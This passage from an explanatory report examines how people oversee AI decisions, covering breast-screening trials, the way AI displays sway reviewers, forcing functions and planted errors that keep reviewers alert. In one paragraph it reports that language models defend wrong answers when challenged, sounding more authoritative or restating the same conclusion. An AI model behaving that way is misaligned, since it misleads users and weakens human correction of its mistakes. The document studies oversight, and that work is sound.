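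Programmes differ in how separate the two readings are. In Germany, two radiologists read the images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and they recall the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. In Skåne, Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, so even ordinary double reading there may involve some anchoring.

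The closest large test of an AI as a separate reader is ScreenTrustCAD. Radiologists read the images without knowing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, and any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus discussion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this study one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a 55-year-old woman whose mammogram was cleared by two radiologists but flagged by the AI. After the discussion, the clinic recalled her and found a 9-millimetre invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node.

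This differs from the tree at the last step, where radiologists resolve the dispute together instead of getting one more independent judgement. The two largest studies of AI in screening, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, differ from the tree much more.

| Workflow | What the AI settles | What readers can see before judging | Who resolves doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Whether the case needs a second person, by agreeing or disagreeing with the first | The case only | A second person, alone |
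| German double reading | Nothing | The images only | Both readers and a head radiologist |
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the images | The AI's risk score, and for the second reader, the first reader's assessment | Two radiologists, if a reader refers the case |
| PRAIM | Nothing | A "normal" tag on more than half of examinations, if they use the AI software | Both readers and a head radiologist |

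### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI is a randomised trial, so it provides the strongest evidence on AI in screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about a tenth of the total.

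The AI influenced readers in several ways, although it did not decide whom to recall. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that readers could see the risk score in their list of cases and beside the images. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and readers were told to turn them on at the end of the reading. They were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Readers could therefore search the images before seeing the marks, but they already knew the risk score.

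| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the final results as a 12% reduction in these cancers. But the difference was only 11 cases and could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes it as nonsignificant. In *Interval cancer,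 sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reliably show only that AI support was not substantially worse. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, just inside the 20% increase they had set as the limit.

The higher sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and many were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so earlier treatment may well help these women. Results from later screening rounds should show how many benefited.

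The trial is strong evidence that hospitals can cut readings by 44% without finding fewer cancers. It is much weaker evidence about readers' independence, because it tested the score, the marks, the recall instructions and the reduced second reading as one package, so it doesn't show whether hiding the score would have made the results better or worse. However, the number of interval cancers did not rise, as it probably would have if low scores had made single readers much less careful.

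Low scores remain the main weakness of this workflow. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, so most interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist who could see the AI's lower score.

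Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had read breast images for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A programme with less experienced readers might not get the same results.

### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and the AI did not determine how many people would read it or which women they would recall. For each examination, radiologists chose whether to use software that displayed the AI's output. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two used that software. A radiologist who used other software didn't see the AI's results.

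In PRAIM, the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the list of cases, where radiologists could see the tag before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed no warning at first. Only if the radiologist judged such an examination unsuspicious did a "safety net" alert mark the suspicious region, and the radiologist could then change the decision or keep it. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert.

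Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and recalled slightly fewer women. The safety net seems to account for most of the gain. It produced alerts in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of those women, about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group. It isn't yet clear how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected also had cancer.

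The "normal" tag, by contrast, may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, doctors confirmed 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI-supported group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI-supported group would have had about 36. Some radiologists may have searched tagged images less carefully, although the numbers are small and the groups may have differed in other ways. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones, but the tagged images were probably easier too. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, the safety net found many more than that.

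The estimated gain of one cancer per 1,000 women also depends on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used the AI software for examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it made cases easier to discuss with colleagues. The control group therefore contained more suspicious examinations. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. The result held up under several checks, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

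### Second reviewers, delay and who breaks ties

In the 10 reanalysed datasets, the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. On average, an organisation would need seven or eight second opinions to gain one more correct decision than with AI-as-advisor. If each opinion took five minutes, each extra correct decision would take a little under 40 minutes of work. This could be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a minor customer refund. Where two people already judge every case, as in breast screening, replacing one of them with the AI should reduce the workload, and the question is whether accuracy holds up.

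Disputed cases also have to wait until the second person is free. In the German programme, women without cancer usually complete the process within two weeks, so a few more hours would hardly matter. An emergency department can't wait hours, but in the meantime it could act on the answer that is easier to reverse, for example by keeping a patient under observation until a second doctor has looked at the scan.

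The most accurate people should usually break the ties. In five of the datasets, Berger's team divided people into thirds by how well they did without AI. When a person from the middle third made the first judgement, a tiebreaker from the top third made the tree 9.7 points more accurate than giving that first person AI advice, while a tiebreaker from the bottom third made it 3.3 points less accurate. A hospital could let junior doctors make the first judgements and reserve senior doctors for disagreements. However, a senior doctor who trained the junior one may make the same mistakes, and a slightly less accurate colleague from elsewhere might correct more of them.

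Tiebreakers should see the case but not the first two answers, or the AI's answer will tend to sway them as it would any other reviewer. An organisation could also mix some agreed cases in with the disputed ones without telling tiebreakers which are which. Tiebreakers would then have less reason to assume somebody had already found a problem, and the organisation could learn how often the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

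## What the AI should show: answers, confidence, reasons or questions

A tiebreaker in a hybrid confirmation tree sees nothing from the AI, but in most other arrangements somebody sees its output, and the organisation can choose what to show. A bank's AI could advise a loan officer to decline an application, give a 30% probability that the applicant will default, or add a paragraph of reasons. It could also set out the evidence for and against lending without recommending a decision, or ask whether anyone has confirmed the applicant's income.

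### Persuading people and informing them

Any of these displays could make people follow the AI more often without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer of yes-or-no answers accepts a share *r* of the AI's right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the reviewer is right in a share

*a·r* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *w*).

The table compares three invented displays for an AI that is right in 85 of 100 cases.

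| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AI errors caught per 100 cases | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 9 | 77% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 50% | 7.5 | 84% |
| Informative | 90% | 30% | 10.5 | 87% |

The persuasive display raises accuracy by seven points even though the reviewer catches fewer errors. This happens whenever the AI is right more than half the time and a display increases acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount. But accepting every answer would give 85% accuracy, so the reviewer is worth having only with the informative display. A test of a display should therefore measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

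### Bare answers and probabilities

A recommendation alone gives people no information about whether to trust it. Its one advantage is that anyone who wants to check it has to look at the case. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) points out that designers who show only a recommendation assume people will consider it carefully.

IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* suggests that an available AI answer can remove a justified doubt. In its experiments, which have not yet been peer reviewed, people could answer or decline each of six questions about visual details in films. The researchers had picked questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, compared with 6% among those who could ask the AI. Across the experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. These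 results don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use.

A probability can show a reviewer which cases need more time, if it is calibrated. The fact-checkers who saw GPT-4o's scores did better than those who judged every case without them. Axios' *In AI we trust* (2019) reported that Stanford physicians made fewer mistakes when the recommendation came with an accuracy estimate.

A reviewer can't tell from a score of 60% what might be wrong, and people can trust numbers without good reason. In an experiment described in VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), 96 computing students and 53 online workers watched robots cross a dangerous landscape. One robot displayed only numbers describing its state. Both groups tended to trust these numbers too much, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant.

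### Written reasons and the screening of proposals

A written reason can give the reviewer a fact to check. But a language model can write as fluent an argument for a wrong answer as for a right one, and the text may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested such reasons at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. They had 72 experts and 156 community screeners decide which of 48 health proposals met the standard for the next round. Each participant worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 (a model now far out of date), or the recommendation with a written rationale.

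Screeners with AI recommendations rejected proposals 9 percentage points more often than those without. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with reasons. Reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on an objective criterion. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

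One likely explanation is that screeners could check objective claims. If GPT-4 wrote that a team had no prototype, screeners could look in the application, but checking a claim that an idea lacked originality would take almost as much judgement as making it. Mouse-tracking data fit this explanation. Screeners who clicked more on recommendations to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override them, especially when the recommendations came with reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

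The team's findings on whether AI help improved decisions changed between versions of the paper. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without it, and that reasons added nothing. In a newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with reasons did not. Reasons brought no benefit in either version, but it is less certain that they cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

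Reasons also changed the kinds of errors screeners made. Wright quotes the researchers as finding that reasons "substantially" increased false negatives, which are proposals that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account by a technology firm, adds that reasons reduced false positives, the weak proposals that screeners let through. Neither source gives the error rates, so it's hard to tell how the harm compares with the benefit. In early screening, false negatives are usually the worse mistake, because weak proposals that advance are reviewed again and rejected ones aren't. The panel had only four experts, though, and its verdicts don't show which proposals would have succeeded.

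Okoone also reports that screeners who never saw GPT-4's recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both AI conditions. If these figures are right, the recommendations caused most of the extra agreement, and the reasons mainly affected which recommendations people followed.

Other recent tests have also found little benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), generated explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change how accurate people were, however persuasive the text was. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed shift plans. When explanations were shown, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, which suggests that reading the explanation replaced checking. However, they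 did not accept significantly more advice, and three participants did not notice the explanations.

### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Reasons could do more damage where the person has information the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which affected the correct answer more than either of the other ratings did. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

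Participants decided on each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. Some saw no reasoning, some saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and some saw three.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, no fit rating | Agreement with AI, fit rating known | Accuracy gained in the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
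| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Once participants knew the fit rating, they had good reason to depart from the AI more often. They did, but those who had seen the AI's reasoning departed from it less than those who hadn't. Shortening the reasoning made little difference. Everyone had made their own judgement first, so recording a provisional answer doesn't fully protect people from a persuasive text.

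The effect is smaller than the paper's title suggests. Participants who saw reasoning still gained at least 15 points in the second phase. They may also have gained less partly because they started out more accurate. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning made people modestly more accurate while they and the AI had the same information. The task was artificial, and a recruiter who had met the candidates might hold on to a personal impression more firmly than participants did to a number.

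Explanations can also complement people's private knowledge. In one experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants used an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default. They undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and improved their decisions. Perhaps an explanation that shows which facts the AI used helps people notice what it left out, whereas an argument for a conclusion distracts them from the omission.

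### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI can present evidence for several possible answers and leave the choice to the person, which Miller calls a hypothesis-driven approach. This approach could help people notice evidence against their first idea, though the AI still selects which evidence they see.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this approach with recommendations. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. One group worked alone, and the others used prepared output from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time.

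Like Berger's team, the researchers used signal detection theory. Besides sensitivity, they measured the criterion, which is how much evidence a person wants before saying yes. Two airport guards could be equally good at reading X-ray images, but one opens a bag on slight suspicion and the other only when nearly certain. The suspicious guard finds more weapons and also opens more harmless bags. If *H* is the share of present themes that a person detects and *F* the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, the criterion is

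*c* = −½ · [*z(H)* + *z(F)*],

where *z* again converts a share into standard deviations. Zero means no leaning either way, and a positive number means reluctance to say yes.

| Display | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

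Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but everyone who saw a recommendation demanded less evidence before saying yes. The explanation produced the largest change. Letting people explore alternatives didn't undo a recommendation's influence. This matters to an organisation that lists counterarguments under the AI's answer and expects people to judge as if the answer weren't there.

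Whether the lower criterion is harmful depends on the task. Without AI, the criterion was about 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. With explanations it was about 0.82, so they were still reluctant, but less so. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, that change would raise correct detections from about 25% to 37% and false reports from 5% to 9%. A forensic laboratory may find four more false matches in every 100 non-matching pairs unacceptable, while a cancer clinic might welcome the same change because it would detect more cancers.

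People took longer with the evidence-only display, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. Its advantage over the bare recommendation, 0.10 on the criterion, is small enough to be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, but they tested only laypeople, some of whom knew more about such puzzles than others.

### The AI as critic or questioner

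An AI can also argue against a person's answer. This could reach people who are confident but wrong and would never ask for advice. The danger is that a language model can write a plausible objection even to a correct answer.

Suppose a person is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI objects every time. If the objections make the person abandon a tenth of the correct answers, that adds eight mistakes. To break even, the person must also correct eight of the 20 wrong answers, or 40%, which is four times the rate at which they abandon correct ones.

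People can benefit more easily from an AI that objects only when it has separately reached a different answer. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, 17 of the AI's 29 objections would be justified, so even a person who accepted a random half of them would do slightly better. But this AI stays silent when it makes the same mistake as the person, when an AI that objects to everything would give them a reason to look again.

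Challenging the AI isn't a reliable check either. Keith Ferrazzi's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* describes a Harvard Business School paper on how a model's replies change when users challenge it. The replies may sound more authoritative, add steps and variables, or acknowledge the concern and then return to the same conclusion. The model could reply the same way if its answer were correct, so users learn little from these replies. Checking a source outside the conversation is safer.

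Questions avoid some of these problems because they don't have to contain an answer. "What did you learn in the interview that isn't in the résumé?" would remind a recruiter to use information the AI lacks, though "Have you considered the gap in her employment?" is closer to a recommendation to reject. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest that an AI could ask for the user's knowledge before it settles on a recommendation, but they didn't test this, and they note that users may not realise what they know that the AI doesn't. According to Okoone, the researchers who ran the screening experiment have proposed showing reasons both to accept and to reject a proposal. Both ideas are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them than there is that one-sided reasons persuade people.

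### When reasons make checking cheaper

People may ignore explanations because many take as much work to check as the task itself. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos, whose paper argues that explanations can reduce overreliance, describes an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. People could check the AI by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so they accepted its answer. She argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. For example, checking a route drawn through a maze takes far less effort than finding one, because it is easy to see if the route crosses a wall.

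Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations rarely help a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. In their view, an explanation is useful if it lets someone verify the answer, whether or not it accurately describes the AI's reasoning.

If a better display let people do the five-minute check in the earlier example in one minute without missing more errors, the time spent per error found would fall from 625 minutes to 125 when the AI is wrong in one case in 100. A check that had stopped being worthwhile because the AI improved could become worthwhile again.

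Checking what the AI wrote isn't always enough. In the hiring experiment, a participant could have checked every step of the reasoning and found no fault, because the problem was that the AI hadn't been given a rating. The display should also state what information the AI used and what it didn't have.

Designers seldom find out whether their AI's explanations help anyone. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI, according to Bug's Croatian news report *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*. Only 126 of them, or 0.7%, backed their claims with tests on people.

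### A test for managers

A manager can judge any display by whether it lets the reviewer check the AI's claim faster than redoing the work. A loan officer can quickly check an income figure that links to the matching line on the payslip. But to check a paragraph describing the applicant as a prudent borrower, the officer would have to read the whole file.

Polished writing can make this harder to judge. On 1 October 2026, Google paused most new submissions to a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws in its open-source software, after a surge of mostly invalid automated reports. Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026), a commentary, argues that AI has made such reports easier to write but no easier to verify. A script that reproduces the flaw would help an engineer more than another page of explanation. The commentary also notes that every number in a market study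 can be correct even though the survey went to the wrong customers. A reviewer would need to see who answered and what they were asked.

The manager can test the display on past cases with known answers, including many that the AI got wrong. One group of reviewers uses the display, another sees only the AI's answer, and a third does the work from scratch. The manager then compares how long each group takes, how many AI errors it catches and how many correct answers it rejects. Suppose redoing a case takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, while checking it with the display takes two minutes and catches 60%. If the AI is wrong in one case in 20, reviewers spend 250 minutes per error caught when they redo cases and about 67 minutes when they use the display. The display is the better choice for small refunds, but a hospital might not accept missing twice as many errors.

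Reasons that fail this test may still have other uses, such as exposing discrimination. When explanations in Chan's study showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, people were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on loans being repaid, they avoided the explanations. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which explanations that highlighted gender raised overrides by 4.5 percentage points, but those overrides were no more accurate than others. A bank could hide the reasons from the loan officer until the officer has decided, and give them to an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the loans.

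## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

Reviewers may not check AI output even when checking is easy. Someone who finds nothing wrong with the first 50 reports of the day may look less closely at the 51st. Over months, they may also lose the skill needed to spot errors. Attention can lapse within an afternoon and return after a break, but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild, so an organisation needs separate measures for each.

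### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function interrupts reviewers just before they accept the AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes a well-known early test with AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

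The researchers tried three forcing functions. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

| Meals on which people found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
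|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They still did much worse on those meals than people without AI, and their accuracy over all meals barely changed. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the result as reduced reliance on both wrong and right predictions. None of the three designs clearly beat the others.

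People rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. People also liked them slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction may get one that helps people less when the AI is wrong.

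People who enjoy demanding thought improved from 8% to 29% at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, and the others improved nearly as much, from 9% to 26%. The paper's conclusion that most of the benefit went to the first group is true only of the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment, with a sample of 373, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

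### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer AI output. Many AI systems now list the steps they propose to take, and a reviewer who finds a mistake in this plan can keep it out of the finished work. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing customers' reviews of an app. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

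One group picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who examined assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and those who considered what might change overlooked the most. The only significant difference in overreliance was between these two groups. Neither differed reliably from the people who only clicked "Proceed", so the experiment suggests that asking people to examine assumptions works better than asking them what might change, but it doesn't show that either question works better than none.

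The paper also calls its adjusted and unadjusted results consistent, but they rank the groups in exactly opposite orders. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both questions, 52% for no question and 58% for the what-if question. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were easier. The most likely explanation is that this analysis swapped right and wrong answers, in which case examining assumptions would have given 67% accuracy and no question 48%. Until the researchers clarify this, their recommendation of the assumptions question is only weakly supported.

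The questions did not significantly increase the overall workload. People who answered both rated them most helpful, although they did not catch significantly more errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often prompted participants to return to source documents they had barely looked at. Getting reviewers to do this is probably the most useful thing a forcing function can do, and a box they only have to tick wouldn't achieve it.

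Forcing functions also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 cases adds 100 minutes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest reserving forcing functions for the small share of cases where they would help most. Using the wait on only the 20 riskiest cases would add 10 minutes. Payment and immediate feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective. Both methods work without a delay, but they require cases with known answers.

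### Why rare errors slip through

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* attributes this effect to people looking at fewer objects, deciding sooner that nothing is there, and becoming less willing to report a target.

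These experiments used images, but people who review text or code may well behave similarly. Suppose an AI improves from five errors per 100 cases to one, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 15% to 30%. The errors that get through still fall, from 0.75 to 0.3 per 100 cases, but that is a factor of 2.5 instead of the factor of five there would have been if the miss rate had stayed at 15%.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets, including making them wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Forcing functions that only make people wait may also fail, since people can spend the extra seconds without searching. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of seven experiments in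 which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

### Planting known errors

Airport security has the most established version of this remedy. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives feedback. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport learns how many each screener detects. At one European airport, the average was 88%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

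Becker and colleagues tested a similar method on students. In their first experiment, 102 people searched for a letter T among 12 shapes, and a T appeared in one in 10 of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 trials that each contained a known T and gave feedback improved detection on the real trials. Spreading the extra trials through the session worked about as well as grouping half as many extra targets into one block.

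A later experiment, with 81 people, used two targets, T and O. One made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%.

| Real targets detected | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds together | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| The kind planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The kind planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% (difference not significant) |

Eye tracking in another of the experiments showed that the benefit was uneven because people looked more at objects that resembled the target planted most often. If an organisation planted only invented figures in AI reports, reviewers might get better at spotting wrong numbers but no better at noticing a missing warning.

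Planted targets helped even when people received no feedback on them. People who received feedback detected more targets overall (75.1% compared with 68.0%), but planted targets did not significantly increase that advantage. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because people who miss a planted target would otherwise never learn it was there.

Results from real workplaces are limited. Becker and colleagues cite research that found airports using projected images detected threats better than airports that didn't, but the performance data are classified. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A second reader may therefore be a better use of money for organisations that can afford one.

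No one seems to have published a test of whether regularly planting errors in AI output keeps reviewers alert. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors only to measure how many of the errors people caught, as Beck and colleagues did in the emissions task.

Measurement alone could still be valuable. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists worked through AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The radiologists may have become more efficient or started letting more mistakes through. Including a few known errors in each batch would help show which happened.

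Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If a team catches 80% of the planted errors and finds 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the team missed about 10. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the true number missed is higher.

### Planting errors safely and fairly

A planted error must never reach a patient or a customer. The software should hold back each altered case until the reviewer has responded, then restore the original whether or not the reviewer noticed the error. Someone must also review the original, because it may contain a real mistake.

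Planted errors need to look genuine. When 51 airport screeners rated 600 projected threat images from their own airport, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons. An organisation can reduce this risk by reusing its own AI's past mistakes, including things it left out.

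The number of planted errors matters too. In Becker's first experiment, planting targets throughout the session raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a company plants one error per 100 cases, reviewers still see errors in about 2% of cases. That may be enough to measure how well the team detects errors over time, but too few to make reviewers more alert.

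Reviewers should know that the company plants errors and what it does with the results. One month's results are a poor measure of one person's skill. Someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run and sees 10 planted ones a month will catch six or fewer in about one month in eight. A manager who disciplined people for scoring 60% or less would regularly punish competent reviewers. The company should also count false alarms, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It seems fairest to use individual results for coaching, and to discipline someone only after a persistent pattern over many cases.

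### Making people explain how they judged

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) supports this with an experiment in which people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer events that the aid failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

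It matters what people are held accountable for. In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to explain their judgement to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. They also distinguished accountability for the process of judging from accountability for the outcome. The flight experiment did not compare the two, so it doesn't show which works better for people using automation.

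There is still a good reason to hold reviewers who use AI accountable for their process rather than for outcomes. If a bank judges loan officers only by whether loans are repaid, an officer who always follows a good AI will usually look competent. The bank could instead pick a few decisions at random and ask officers which documents they opened, what they compared and what would have changed their minds. Officers would have to know about these questions before they decide, since people who learn of them only afterwards may invent a justification. The person asking should not reveal whether they agree with the AI, and should ask about acceptances as well as overrides, so that accepting the AI's advice doesn't become the easier choice.

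### Rotation and limits on load

Organisations can also limit how long people review without a break. EU aviation rules normally limit security screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from it. The right limit for reviewing contracts or AI-written code could be very different, and there is little direct evidence on what it should be. A company could test this by comparing how many planted errors people catch early and late in a session.

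Reviewers should rotate through different kinds of work. Moving from one queue of AI drafts to another gives them variety, but they are still approving someone else's answer. An hour of writing reports or examining cases from scratch would also give them practice.

A limit on the number of cases per reviewer has to allow enough time to check each one carefully. If a reviewer can concentrate on checking for three hours a day and a careful check takes six minutes, the limit is 30 cases. If 90 cases arrive, the reviewer could check each for two minutes, or check 30 carefully and leave the rest unchecked. Suppose 5% of cases contain an error, and a careful check finds 80% of errors while a quick one finds 20%. Quick checks on all 90 would catch 0.9 errors on average, while careful checks on a random 30 would catch 1.2. Quick checks would catch more only if they found over about 27% of errors,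 a third of the rate for careful checks.

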